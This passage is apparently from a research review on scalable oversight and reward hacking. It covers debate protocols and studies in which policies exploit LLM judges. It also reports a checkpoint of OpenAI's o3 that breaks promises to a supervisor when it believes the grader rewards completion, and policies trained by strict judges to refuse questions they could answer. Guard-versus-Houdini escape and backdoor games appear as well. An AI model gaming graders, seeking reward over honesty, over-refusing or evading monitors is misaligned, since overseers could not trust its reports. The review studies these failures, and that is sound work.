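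The second part does not need stability. The prover gains nothing on average from an unstable argument for a wrong answer, but it may also gain nothing from an unstable argument for a right one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore describe stability as necessary for usefulness but not for safety. The distinction matters a lot for mathematics, where a single false step can ruin a proof. They suggest that debaters could handle mathematical subclaims by writing proofs that a computer can check, and leave less exact claims to the debate.

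Another way to get stability is to gather many independent pieces of evidence for each claim and take a vote. If ten studies support a claim, an error in one of them matters little. But if all ten used the same faulty dataset, they amount to one piece of evidence, and the protocol does not check for this. A developer who relies on voting needs the evidence to be independent for safety as well as stability, because a shared error could make a false claim look well supported.

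*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) gives a simpler account of the protocol. In the comments, Barnes praised the proof but wrote that the protocol does not solve the examples in the 2020 post. The difficulty there was to accept long honest arguments while rejecting obfuscated ones, and a protocol that may reject both can easily avoid being fooled. Barnes fairly describes what the theorem leaves open. How much this gap matters depends on how often true answers have stable arguments, which nobody has measured.

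Irving acknowledged another limit in the same discussion. The prover and estimator have to be similar models, so that the estimator has the same knowledge as the prover. A much stronger prover could make arguments that it understands and the estimator does not.

### Fewer checks, up to a point

Li and colleagues replaced the probabilities with a simpler true-or-false answer from the prover for each subclaim. If the critic shows that the argument is less stable than the agreed limit, the prover loses. Otherwise the critic picks a subclaim at random, favouring those that matter more to the conclusion, and the debate continues from there. The critic needs to understand how the argument fits together but doesn't need to know which part is wrong. This version also gives a guarantee for each question, whereas the earlier theorem holds only on average.

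If the prover's answer is wrong, a debate with d rounds catches it with probability at least 1/ρ^d. With five rounds, 99 subclaims per claim and a ρ of 4, the full argument has about 9.5 billion endpoints, yet a single debate catches a wrong answer with probability at least 1/1,024, so about 3,000 debates would catch it 95% of the time.

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if the only way to learn whether an endpoint is true is to ask the judge. To be right with probability 1 − e, a checker needs at least (1 − 2e)ρ^d judgments. For the 100-step argument, being right 90% of the time takes at least 80 judgments. This is the strongest support for the idea that some flaws are beyond any critic, since no change to the rules of debate would help much. But the assumption is demanding, because a critic that understands the subject may know which steps are suspicious before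 asking the judge, and the proof does not cover that kind of knowledge.

### A first attempt at training

The theorem shows that a good estimator exists, but not that training will find one. The proof builds the estimator with a procedure that needs the true answers at every step, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that nobody could run this procedure. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried ordinary training instead.

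They used a 1-billion-parameter Llama model as both prover and estimator, on questions from QuALITY, the reading test that Wen and colleagues also used. GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash stood in for the human judge. Training ran for up to 100 iterations. In each one, the estimator trained to reduce the squared difference between its probabilities and the judge's verdicts. The prover trained only in every fifth iteration, using GRPO with a KL penalty, so it had at most 20 updates.

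Neither model learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. In a sample debate from a run with a 3-billion-parameter model, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50% even though it had the passage. A run with an 8-billion-parameter model took four days for 120 iterations and also showed no sustained improvement.

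Guan and Hou call this degenerate play and say that the agents exploited weaknesses in the estimator or settled into uninformative strategies. The measurements support the second description better. The prover's KL divergence from its starting model stayed almost flat, so the prover had hardly changed and can't have learned much about exploiting anything. Guan and Hou compare it to a fixed policy that sometimes wins by chance.

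Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a structural mismatch between the game's incentives and gradient-based training, rather than to scale alone, but one small study cannot establish that. The prover could not write coherent subclaims, let alone answer them all correctly, so the study did not meet the conditions for the theorem's first part. The estimator was far from the well-adapted opponent that the second part requires. The debates were also shallow, and Guan and Hou did not measure obfuscation or plant hidden flaws. The study therefore provides almost no evidence against the theorem, and none about whether prover-estimator debate stops obfuscated arguments. It does give a reason to doubt that setting up the rewards is enough to produce the play the theorem describes. Guan and Hou sensibly propose first training an estimator to give reliable probabilities, and testing obfuscation only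 once the basic game works.

### Which flaws trained models have produced

In the experiments so far, critics could have caught most of the flaws they missed. Zhou's small judge accepted wrong answers to problems it could solve on its own, and RLAC's frozen critic exposed errors in programs less often than the retrained one. Experiments with trained models have documented such failures well, and training or instructions can fix them.

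Other flaws can be found only with more computation than the critic has, in the form of a larger model, more time to reason or more attempts. Researchers have observed this too, for instance with Zhou's 1.7-billion-parameter judge, which got most of the coding problems wrong itself. A flaw in the argument with 100 subclaims is also of this kind if a developer can afford to check them all. At a dollar a check, finding it costs at most $100. Each further layer of subclaims multiplies that cost, until no developer could pay it.

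Flaws that are intractable for both sides have not been demonstrated in trained models. The evidence for them consists of the physics debates, examples from logic and number theory, and the lower bound from Li and colleagues. That absence is only mildly reassuring, because researchers mostly choose tasks with answer keys and short solutions, where somebody can find the mistake. In the discussion with Barnes, Irving said that experiments since 2020 had been too weak in various ways to detect the problem, and called for datasets designed to look for it.

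Training also puts little pressure on a policy to produce obfuscated arguments while simpler mistakes still earn a high reward. If a judge accepts a fluent solution with a wrong sum, training will reinforce such solutions long before it reaches anything more elaborate. Obfuscation might therefore appear only after critics reliably catch the flaws they are able to find. It could appear even if the generator does not plan to deceive, because a judge that rewards every argument in which the critic finds no flaw also rewards arguments with flaws that no critic can find.

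## Which critic errors a policy finds and carries to new problems

If training reinforces simple mistakes long before elaborate ones, it should be possible to tell which simple mistakes come first. The answer matters to the dispute between the hopeful and pessimistic views. Developers can find and patch the errors if policies exploit only a handful of peculiar ones, but if a policy learns a general habit of writing whatever the critic overrates, a patch mostly shifts the exploitation to other errors. Experiments from late 2026 show which errors a policy finds and which of those it then exploits on problems it never trained on.

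### Exposure

An audit of a judge can show which bad answers it accepts, but not which of them a policy will exploit, because reinforcement learning can only reinforce what the policy already writes. Lyu and colleagues combine the two in a quantity they call exposure:

exposure = N × p × FPR

Exposure is the expected number of rewarded examples of a pattern per step when training begins. It equals N × p × FPR, where N is the number of answers sampled per step, the propensity p is the share of the starting policy's answers that follow the pattern, and FPR is the share of problems on which the judge wrongly accepts the pattern. With 256 answers per step, a pattern that makes up 2% of answers and is wrongly accepted 60% of the time has an exposure of 256 × 0.02 × 0.6, or about 3.1. A pattern that the judge always wrongly accepts, but that the policy writes once in 10,000 answers, has an exposure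 of about 0.03.

The patterns in this study were 14 kinds of answer with no mathematical work and no result. The judges had the answer key and graded the policy's ordinary answers with 93–99% accuracy, so ordinary mistakes earned little reward. But only 19 of 174,760 responses from the policy, a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, matched any of the 14 patterns.

Before reinforcement learning, Lyu and colleagues planted patterns of content-free answers in the policy. They fine-tuned it on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with some replaced by content-free ones. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and these shares rotated across three versions of the starting policy so that every pattern had every share once. This made the policy's tendency to produce a pattern independent of the judge's tendency to accept it.

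The 36 main runs used seven judges. Four of the judges each supplied the reward for six runs, three on hard problems and three on easy ones. The other three judges supplied it for nine runs in total, all on hard problems. The remaining three runs were controls without planted patterns. Lyu and colleagues counted a pattern as exploited once the share of test answers that followed it, were wrong and fooled the judge had risen by at least 5 percentage points in two consecutive evaluations. This happened in 12 runs. The table shows how often each measure, taken before training, identified the pattern that the policy exploited first.

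| Pattern with the highest | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 of 12 |
| False-positive rate | 6 of 12 |
| Propensity | 2 of 12 |

In five of the 12 runs, the first pattern exploited had neither the highest false-positive rate nor the highest propensity.

No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took hold in the main runs, so the pattern in the example, at 3.1, would be a candidate. Of the 21 hard-problem runs with planted patterns, 13 had a pattern that reached 1.92. Twelve of those 13 ended in exploitation, and none of the other eight did. The cutoff probably depends on the length of the runs, which was 300 steps, and weaker patterns might take hold in a longer run. Each exploited pattern had collected between 234 and 804 rewards before it took hold, and the time this took was roughly inversely proportional to its exposure. For an exposure of 3.1, the fitted curve puts the start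 of exploitation at around step 90.

The result is less decisive for predicting whether a policy will exploit a pattern at all, because the false-positive rate alone does almost as well as exposure. In the runs with the first four judges, exposure ranked a randomly chosen exploited pattern above a randomly chosen unexploited one 97% of the time, compared with 94% for the false-positive rate. The judge's accuracy on ordinary answers did not help predict exploitation. One judge was fine-tuned from another and graded ordinary answers more accurately, but the policy exploited it in all three hard-problem runs and exploited the original in only one. The fine-tuned judge accepted the worst pattern on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original.

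Planted patterns made up a large share of the fine-tuning examples, about a quarter. In six further runs, Lyu and colleagues planted only two patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. They chose each pair so that one pattern was more common and the other fooled the judge more often. Exposure correctly predicted which pattern the policy would exploit first in all six runs. How well it would work on patterns nobody planted is still unknown, because the control runs produced no exploitation.

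The formula may help explain why a judge without an answer key is much easier to exploit. In the worked example at the start of this report, 20% of the generator's answers were fluent mistakes, and the judge accepted 90% of them. With 256 answers per step, the exposure is about 46, even though nobody planted these mistakes. This is consistent with Wang's observation that policies began exploiting such judges from the first step, but nobody has yet tested whether exposure predicts which kinds of ordinary mistake will spread.

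### Patching a loophole

Lyu and colleagues also repeated four of their runs with a rule that rejected one pattern outright, as a developer might after finding a loophole. In two runs, they blocked the pattern that fooled the judge most often. The policy had first exploited a different pattern in the original runs, and it did so again. In the other two, they blocked the pattern the policy had exploited first, and the policy exploited another one instead, only 10 steps later than in the original run in one case and 20 steps later in the other.

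These starting policies had 14 planted patterns, so they had plenty of replacements available, whereas a policy with one bad habit might have none. The experiment still shows that a developer can easily patch the wrong loophole. A developer using the judge's false-positive rates would have made the wrong prediction in all four runs, while one using exposure would have been right in three.

Exposure describes only the starting policy. In six runs, a second pattern took hold after the first, and each time the judge accepted the second pattern more often than the first. In one of these runs, the policy initially wrote pattern A in 2.2% of its answers and pattern B in 0.4%. The judge accepted A on 61% of problems and B on 90%, both well above the roughly 22% of the policy's answers it accepted overall. A earned far more rewards because the policy wrote it more than five times as often, and it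 took hold at step 50.

Once most answers follow A, the average acceptance rate approaches 61% and A no longer has an advantage, but B still beats the average by almost 30 points. B took hold at step 70 and had replaced A by the end of the run. In a second run with the same two patterns, the policy had stopped writing B by then, so A remained dominant. A policy tends to start with the error it produces most often and may then move to a worse one if it still occasionally produces that one.

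### Why hard problems matter

In the main runs, the policy exploited the judge only on hard problems, which it had originally solved in one or two of eight attempts, and never on easy ones, which it had solved in five to seven. Lyu and colleagues had 12 pairs of runs to compare. The runs in each pair used the same judge and starting policy and differed only in the problems. The policy exploited the judge on the hard problems alone in seven pairs and on neither set in the other five.

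Hard problems did not make the judges more gullible. Early in training, they accepted 14.7% of content-free answers on both sets. What differed was the size of the reward after GRPO had rescaled it. In a group of eight answers, of which the judge accepts a share q, the advantage of each accepted answer is

√( 7(1 − q) / (8q) )

This is GRPO's usual advantage written in terms of q. The standard deviation here has 7 rather than 8 in its denominator, which makes these advantages slightly smaller than those calculated earlier in this report. If the judge accepts one answer in eight, that answer gets an advantage of 2.47; if it accepts four, each gets 0.94. On a hard problem, a content-free answer may well be the only one the judge accepts. On an easy problem, the judge also accepts several correct answers, so the content-free answer gets a smaller advantage.

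Training makes a pattern more common only if its acceptance rate is above the group's average. In the first 10 steps, the judges that proved vulnerable accepted 19–23% of answers to hard problems and 61–67% of answers to easy ones. The pattern in the earlier example, with its 60% acceptance rate, would be far above average on the hard problems but slightly below average on the easy ones, where training would make it rarer however often the policy wrote it. A score that accounts for the average acceptance rate separated exploited from unexploited patterns with a 99% success rate, compared with 97% for exposure alone.

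Some versions of GRPO don't divide by the standard deviation. Lyu and colleagues calculate that even without this division, an accepted answer on a hard problem would get more than twice the advantage of one on an easy problem. The two sets of problems came from different mixtures of sources, so difficulty may not be the whole cause. The result is still a concern because a critic is most useful to developers on hard problems.

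### Habits that spread with the reward

A policy can also pick up a bad habit that no critic ever rewarded by mistake. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation, which biologists use for the way a trait becomes more or less common under natural selection. For a property that can be read off the prompt and the answer, it takes the form

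change in the average trait = Cov(ω, s)

Here s is the answer's score for the trait, and ω is the factor by which a training step multiplies that answer's probability. If 30% of answers have the trait and a step makes each of them 10% more likely, the covariance is 0.03 and the share rises to 33%. The trait can spread without increasing the reward itself, as long as it is more common among the answers that are rewarded. If no sampled answer has the trait, the covariance is zero and the trait cannot spread, which is also why exposure depends on propensity.

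Because this is an identity and calculating ω requires the updated policy, the equation can explain a change afterward but can't forecast one. Soubki and colleagues also demonstrate the process with a half-billion-parameter model, which they trained on multiple-choice arithmetic with someone else's suggested answer in the prompt. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. When the suggestions in training were right at least half the time, the model came to follow almost every wrong suggestion on a separate set of questions. This happened even though the reward contained no errors, because the rewarded answers often followed the suggestion.

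Perfecting the critic would not have prevented this. Different training questions might have, since the shortcut stops paying once the suggestions are mostly wrong.

### Errors that stay with their question

The model in that experiment could apply its habit to any question that came with a suggestion. Many critic errors can't be exploited with such a general habit. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) distinguished the kinds of error that carry over to new problems from the kinds that don't. They trained two policies, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, to answer short factual questions from memory or say "I don't know". An answer earned 1 if the grader accepted it and 0 otherwise, while "I don't know" earned 0.5, so answering was worthwhile only if the grader was more likely than not to accept. Each run used 750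 training questions and about as many different ones for testing.

The policies learned wrong answers that their judge accepted, but they learned them separately for each question. On training questions, a judge accepted its own policy's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did. On new questions, the gap was 3 points. Yue and Vance also built an artificial grader that accepted a fixed, arbitrarily chosen 35% of wrong answers. By the end of training, it accepted 83–85% of its policies' wrong answers to training questions, but only 35–36% on new questions, as expected by chance.

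Correct verdicts carried over just as poorly, since a verdict on one fact is of little help with a question about an unrelated one. Policies trained with the answer key were no better at choosing which new questions to answer than the untrained model was when it sampled 32 answers to each question and abstained where they disagreed most. Yue and Vance estimate that a knowledgeable grader added about one corrected answer per hundred new questions.

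By contrast, a policy can use the form of an answer on any problem. In all eight runs where Yue and Vance used a grader that favoured long answers, the policy gave longer answers to new questions. This reconciles their findings with the exploitation described earlier. Lyu and colleagues' content-free answers and the tidy but wrong solutions from Zhou's policy fit any problem, and both studies measured the effect on problems outside the training set. In Wang's example of the children's drawings, a fluent presentation got the wrong total of 31 past the judge, and a policy could use that presentation on other problems even though the total would be useless there.

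Whether a critic's error affects new problems depends partly on whether the policy can recognize where the error applies. Errors scattered over individual answers, even consistent ones, mainly reduce accuracy on the training questions, but an error tied to a style of answer or a recognizable kind of question can affect every problem of that sort.

### Twelve rejected capitals

The clearest case of an error tied to a kind of question is a critic that underrates good answers. Yue and Vance's judges estimated the probability that each answer was correct, without an answer key. At the default threshold of 50%, a Qwen judge accepted 70–80% of the untrained policies' answers, many of them wrong, and the policies trained against it learned to answer every question. Yue and Vance made the judge stricter, as a developer naturally would, by raising the threshold until it accepted 35% of answers, which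 put the threshold at 98%. The judge then rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic because it gave that answer a 96% chance of being correct.

Of the 750 training questions, 17 were about the capital of a former state. Llama answered 12 of them correctly, but the judge rejected 11 of those 12 answers. After training, Llama responded "I don't know" to 98% of the 187 other questions about former states' capitals that it had answered correctly before, including those about Yugoslavia and Austria-Hungary. It still answered almost all questions about present-day capitals.

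To test whether those 12 verdicts were responsible, Yue and Vance copied a judge's rejections onto the training questions and changed only those verdicts by hand. They did this at two levels of strictness. The table gives the share of known former-state capitals that Llama refused on new questions.

| Answers the grader accepts overall | All 12 accepted | All 12 rejected |
|---|---|---|
| As many as the answer key | 5% | 90% |
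| 35% | 31% | 97% |

At the stricter setting, rejecting just four of the 12 was enough for Llama to refuse 85% of these capitals.

The policy's abstentions also differed more between topics than the judge's rejections did. When Llama gave a right answer, a judge from the OLMo family of open models rejected it 84% of the time if the question was about a former state, but only 46% of the time if the state still exists. After training with that judge, the policy abstained on 89% of the former-state questions and 5% of the present-day ones. The reward scheme probably accounts for much of this. Abstaining earns 0.5. If the judge accepts 16% of right answers about former states and 54% of those about present-day states, answering correctly earns an average of 0.16 and 0.54. A policy that can distinguish the two kinds of question earns the most by always abstaining on one and always answering the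 other if the judge's acceptance rates fall on opposite sides of one half, even if the rates are close.

Llama could still name the capitals. When Yue and Vance prevented it from writing "I don't know", it correctly answered about 95% of the questions it had been refusing. In total, it refused no more questions it could answer than policies trained with equally strict random rejections did, but its refusals had become concentrated in particular categories.

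Using a majority vote of five judges did not help. Set to accept the same 35% of answers, the vote still rejected 10 or 11 of the 12 training answers, and the resulting policies refused 85% and 95% of the questions about former-state capitals that they had previously answered correctly. Although the judges came from different developers, they often rejected the same right answers. When one judge rejected a right answer, at least two of three others did too in 76–88% of cases. Zhou's judges had similarly accepted the same mistakes.

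Yue and Vance found that policies trained with the strict judges learned to refuse a second category of questions, those about which country something is in. These policies refused 83% of the ones that Llama had answered correctly almost every time. Policies trained with equally strict random rejections refused 42%, so about half of these refusals came from strictness alone. Policies trained with the answer key refused 3%.

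As a remedy, Yue and Vance propose training without the judge. They rewarded an answer to a training question if at least 20 of the untrained policy's 32 answers agreed on it, and otherwise rewarded only "I don't know". On new questions, this method scored within 0.2 points of training with the answer key on a 100-point scale, averaged over six combinations of policy and dataset, and the policies refused only about a tenth of the questions about former-state capitals. The method avoids a second model's biases about kinds of question, but it still reflects the policy's own overconfidence. In one combination, it scored 3.4 points below the answer key because the policy often agreed with itself on wrong answers. The method also requires a small labelled sample to set the cutoff, and answers short enough to match against each other.

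A KL penalty kept these policies close to their starting models. Without it, between 22% and 94% of their answers to new questions changed, so errors about single answers may spread more in the many training runs that omit the penalty. Both lost categories also come from one dataset of short factual questions. A test for the same effect in a task that involved refusing requests was inconclusive because the judges' rejections there did not cluster in categories.

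### Policies that follow the grader

A habit such as writing long answers raises scores only with critics that reward it. But a policy that had learned to work out what its grader rewards, and to act on that, could exploit errors it had never been rewarded for exploiting. Patching the critic's errors would then be much less useful. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls this reward-seeking and measures it by how much a model's behaviour changes with its beliefs about the grader.

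A reward-seeking model and one that does the task as intended behave the same way whenever the grader rewards the right thing. To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, made two copies of each model and fine-tuned each copy on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other, the preferences are reversed. They used documents because a model might recognize a preference stated in the prompt as a test.

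They applied the method to checkpoints (saved versions) from a capabilities-focused reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. In one test, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest and could complete a coding task only by breaking that promise. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Told that the grader rewards completion | Told that the grader rewards honesty |
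|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint broke the promise about as often before seeing any documents as after reading that the grader rewards completion. Most of its change came from learning that the grader rewards honesty. This would make sense if it had already assumed that the grader rewarded completion, but the documents also mentioned honesty often, which alone could have made the models more honest.

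A second test makes it less likely that later checkpoints are simply better at absorbing documents. The documents described preferences about coding style, such as whether to use double quotes, and Højmark and colleagues averaged the results over 14 coding evaluations. Over the run, the models sided with the grader against users or developers more often. When the documents set two other parties against each other, the models' choices changed comparatively little. The trend toward siding with the grader was stronger in some evaluations than in others.

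Learning to exploit one kind of error may also encourage reward-seeking in general. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b shifted its behaviour toward the grader's supposed preference by 33 percentage points on average, while a version trained to cheat on tests shifted by 86 points.

Other models may not develop the tendency. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This was a training-course project, and Olmo 3 may have had too little reinforcement learning for the tendency to appear. Still, the result is some evidence that training against a grader does not automatically produce reward-seeking.

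The usual way to stop a model from relying on a shortcut is to train it on more varied cases, including some where the shortcut fails. Soubki and colleagues' model would have learned to ignore suggestions if they had usually been wrong. Højmark and colleagues point out that this may not work for reward-seeking, because a policy that correctly anticipates each grader scores well in every environment, so training never penalizes it. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, sets out a mathematical framework for the pressures that make traits spread in training. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more variety favours strategies that work across environments, including reward-seeking.

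Training on more environments can favor reasoning about the grader over tricks that each work in only one environment. Suppose that training uses 100,000 answers, split evenly among the environments. The policy starts out using a local trick in 2% of its answers in each environment, and reasoning about what the grader will reward in 0.1% of answers everywhere. Both always earn the reward, and neither becomes more common during training. With one environment, the local trick is rewarded 2,000 times and reasoning about the grader 100 times. With 100 environments, each local trick is rewarded only 20 times, while reasoning about the grader is still rewarded 100 times. The counts are equal at 20 environments.

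*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model. The less often a policy reasons about reward at the start, the more varied training has to be for such reasoning to become dominant, but enough variety can make up for a very low starting rate. In real environments, however, a policy may guess wrongly about what a grader rewards, and doing the task as intended also works across environments, at least where the graders are accurate. Variety would favour reward-seeking over honest work mainly in environments where the critic's errors make honest work less rewarding.

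## Whether the capability gap or the critic's own accuracy sets the damage

A policy has to be fairly capable to work out what its critic rewards, so one might expect stronger policies to do more damage with the same critic. On the gap account, the damage depends on how far the policy's ability exceeds the critic's, so every improvement in the policy calls for an equal improvement in the critic. On the critic account, the damage depends on how accurate the critic is, whichever policy trains against it, so a developer can test a critic thoroughly once and keep using it as policies improve.

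One formula covers both. Let P be the policy's ability and J the judge's, on a common scale:

damage = c + p × P − j × J

Here c, p and j are constants. On the gap account, p equals j, so only the difference between P and J matters. On the judge account, p is zero.

Most experiments cannot distinguish the effect of the capability gap from that of the judge's own accuracy because they vary only the judge. When Kenton and colleagues weakened a judge by switching off its reasoning, the same policy exploited it faster. Both accounts predict this, since a worse judge also means a wider gap. Both also predict that larger judges would delay the collapse, as they did in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. Varying only the policy, as Gao and colleagues did with two sizes, shows whether p is near zero for one set of judges but not how p compares with j.

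A crossed design pairs each of several policies with each of several judges. Suppose two policies have abilities of 1 and 2, and two judges have abilities of 2 and 3. If the weaker policy trains against the weaker judge and the stronger policy against the stronger judge, the judge is ahead by 1 in both runs. The damage should then be equal in the two runs if the capability gap sets it, and greater with the weaker judge if the judge's own accuracy sets it.

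### Games between weaker and stronger models

The most explicit model of oversight as a function of capability comes from Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. They had language models play games in which a "Guard" oversees a "Houdini" that tries to get past it. Each model received two Elo ratings per game, one for each role. If the ratings are G and H, the Guard's chance of winning is

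1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

A Guard rated 400 points below its Houdini therefore wins about one game in eleven.

Engels and colleagues then related these ratings to general ability, using scores from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on chatbots' answers. They assumed that ratings stay flat while a model is too weak to play the game, then rise in a straight line as ability increases, and flatten again once extra ability no longer helps. Ratings in a simple counting game followed this pattern.

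| Game | The Guard's task | Effect of greater general ability | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers identify one hidden killer | Both roles improve, the Guard faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the right side after three rounds | The Guard improves, the debaters don't | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden fault in a program | The Houdini improves much faster | 10.0% |
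| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulation | The Guard improves, the Houdini hardly does | 9.4% |

On the straight part of the curves, the formula for the Houdini's lead has the same form as the damage formula, where p is the slope of the Houdini's line and j is the slope of the Guard's. The gap alone would decide the outcome only if the two slopes were equal, but they differed in all four games. In Debate and Wargames, p was close to zero, as the judge account predicts. Wang cites this work as support for the gap account, but half of its games fit the judge account better.

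The Debate result may not carry over to ordinary training. Stronger debaters argue both sides, so their persuasive skill presumably cancels out, whereas a policy facing a single judge has no opponent. In Backdoor Code, stronger Houdinis won more often because more of their backdoors worked. Working backdoors from stronger models were no more likely to get past the Guard than those from weaker models.

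The success estimates account for oversight in several steps, where a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Every step has to succeed, so two steps with a 70% chance each would both succeed only 49% of the time. Debate has the highest estimate, but a judge would be right half the time by guessing. The estimates also extrapolate beyond the data, because the 400-point gap is wider than the 274 points between the weakest and strongest models in the study.

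None of these models was trained for its role. They were prompted to play the Houdini, whereas in reinforcement learning the same judge scores a policy's outputs thousands of times, and training reinforces whatever scores well. The games are therefore weak evidence about how quickly or how far a policy learns to exploit a judge during training.

### Twelve pairings of policy and judge

Wang tried to separate the two accounts during training. Wang trained two policies, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, against eight frozen judges. Four judges were paired with both policies, three with only the smaller one and one with only the larger, for 12 pairings in total. The policies' accuracy on new problems hardly rose in any pairing, so Wang measured how much more easily wrong answers got past the judge.

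For each pairing, Wang set a threshold at which the judge accepted 80% of right answers before training. FPR₀ is the judge's false-positive rate at that threshold before training, and FPR is its rate later on. Then

fooled fraction = (FPR − FPR₀) / (1 − FPR₀)

The fooled fraction is 0 if the judge accepts wrong answers as often as it did at the start and 1 if it accepts all of them. A judge with 3 billion parameters accepted 26.5% of the smaller policy's wrong answers at first and 86% late in training. Its fooled fraction is (0.86 − 0.265) / (1 − 0.265), or about 0.81, so it had lost about four fifths of its initial ability to reject wrong answers.

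Wang measured a judge's accuracy by its AUC, the chance that it scores a random right answer above a random wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The judge's advantage over the policy was

logit(judge's AUC) − logit(policy's accuracy), where logit(x) = log(x / (1 − x))

This scale mixes two skills, ranking answers and solving problems. A judge that guesses has an AUC of 0.5, while a policy that guesses on math problems is almost never right, so an advantage of zero doesn't mean equal ability. The scale is more useful for comparing pairings.

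Before running the 3-billion-parameter judge, Wang chose two comparisons, both using only Qwen2.5 judges. Each compares a pairing in which the judge has a larger advantage with one in which its advantage is smaller.

| Comparison | Policy | Judge | Judge's advantage | Judge's AUC | Steps until half fooled | Fooled fraction, steps 101–150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5B | 3B | 2.40 | 0.844 | 26 | 0.82 |
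| First | 1.5B | 7B | 1.49 | 0.873 | 90 | 0.41 |
| Second | 0.5B | 1.5B | 1.76 | 0.740 | 19 | 0.98 |
| Second | 1.5B | 3B | 0.99 | 0.808 | 37 | 0.65 |

The gap account predicts that the judge with the larger advantage will take at least as long to fool, but in the first comparison the policy fooled that judge 3.5 times sooner. The halfway mark exaggerates the difference, because the fooled fraction for the 7-billion-parameter judge levelled off just below it. At a mark of 0.3, the policy still fooled the judge with the larger advantage 2.6 times sooner.

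In both comparisons, however, the better judge also faced the stronger policy. The results fit the judge account, but they would also fit if stronger policies were slower to exploit a judge. Comparing the two policies against the same judge would test more directly whether p is above zero.

The results were mixed. The larger policy took longer than the smaller one to fool the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, at 37 steps compared with 26. The difference was slight with the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen judge and a small Llama judge. With the 7-billion-parameter judge, the larger policy got halfway first, as the gap account predicts, at about step 90 compared with an estimated 192 for the smaller policy. But three of the smaller policy's four runs against that judge never got halfway, and the two policies were nearly level at the 0.3 mark.

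There was no consistent sign that the more capable policy did more damage, which agrees with what Gao and colleagues found. But both studies tested only two policy sizes. Wang points to 2022 experiments by Pan and colleagues in which more capable agents exploited badly specified rewards more, sometimes with a sudden jump. Two sizes could easily fall on the same side of such a jump.

Across all 12 pairings, judges with a higher initial AUC ended up less deeply fooled. The rank correlation between AUC and the final level of fooling was −0.69, with a 95% interval from −0.94 to −0.14. The correlation with the judge's advantage was only −0.30, and its interval included zero. This favors the judge's own accuracy as the explanation, but the interval for the difference between the two correlations also reaches zero. Neither measure correlated clearly with the speed of exploitation, so the study cannot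 formally separate the two explanations. The measures move largely together because there were only two policies, and the judge's advantage is its AUC on the logit scale minus one of two constants.

In Wang's control run, which used the answer key as the reward, only the larger policy clearly improved. For the smaller policy, a high fooled fraction is therefore evidence of damage only in the sense that the judge accepted more wrong answers. It does not show that the policy missed out on any learning.

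Even if the judge account is broadly right, AUC only partly predicts how often a judge will be fooled. On the smaller policy's answers, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge and an 8-billion-parameter Llama judge had almost the same AUC, 0.844 and 0.842, but their fooled fractions ended at 0.82 and 0.67. Among judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the final fooled fraction ranged from 0.37 for Qwen to 0.85 for OLMo. Wang also held back three judges to test predictions made before training. Ranking them by AUC gave the correct order, but a random ranking would do that one time in six.

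### When the judge is weaker

The gap account is most worrying for judges that are weaker than the policy, and Wang's study hardly tests these. Only one judge was smaller than its policy, a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that graded the 1.5-billion-parameter policy. It solved 58.5% of the test problems by itself and the policy solved 61%, so the two were about equally capable. The policy fooled this judge about as quickly as a judge of its own size, reaching the 0.3 mark at step 18 instead of 17. The final levels were 0.98 and 0.97, so the smaller judge had almost no room to do worse.

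Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied judges clearly weaker than the models they judged, but did no training. A strong model proposed an answer and argued for it. In one condition, the same model also acted as a critic, which could agree or disagree with the answer. The other condition, called consultancy, had no critic. A weaker model from the same developer then judged whether the answer was correct.

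The Qwen and gpt-oss models were tested on competitive programming problems, and Gemini and Claude Opus on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract grid puzzles. The judge's score is macro-F1, which weights performance on right and wrong answers equally, so a judge that accepts everything scores badly. Elasky and colleagues also reviewed transcripts to see how often a judge that reached the right verdict had checked the answer for itself.

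| Strong model → judge | Problems each solves alone | Change in judge's score with a critic | Judge checked: without critic → with critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B → Qwen3.5-35B | 74%, 65% | +14.0 points | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro → Gemini 3 Flash | 63%, 13% | +14.0 points | 88% → 91% |
| Opus 4.6 → Opus 4.5 | 61%, 29% | +15.7 points | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120b → gpt-oss-20b | 68%, 59% | +1.4 points | 82% → 31% |
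| Qwen3.5-35B → Qwen3-4B | 65%, 52% | −0.2 points | 67% → 53% |

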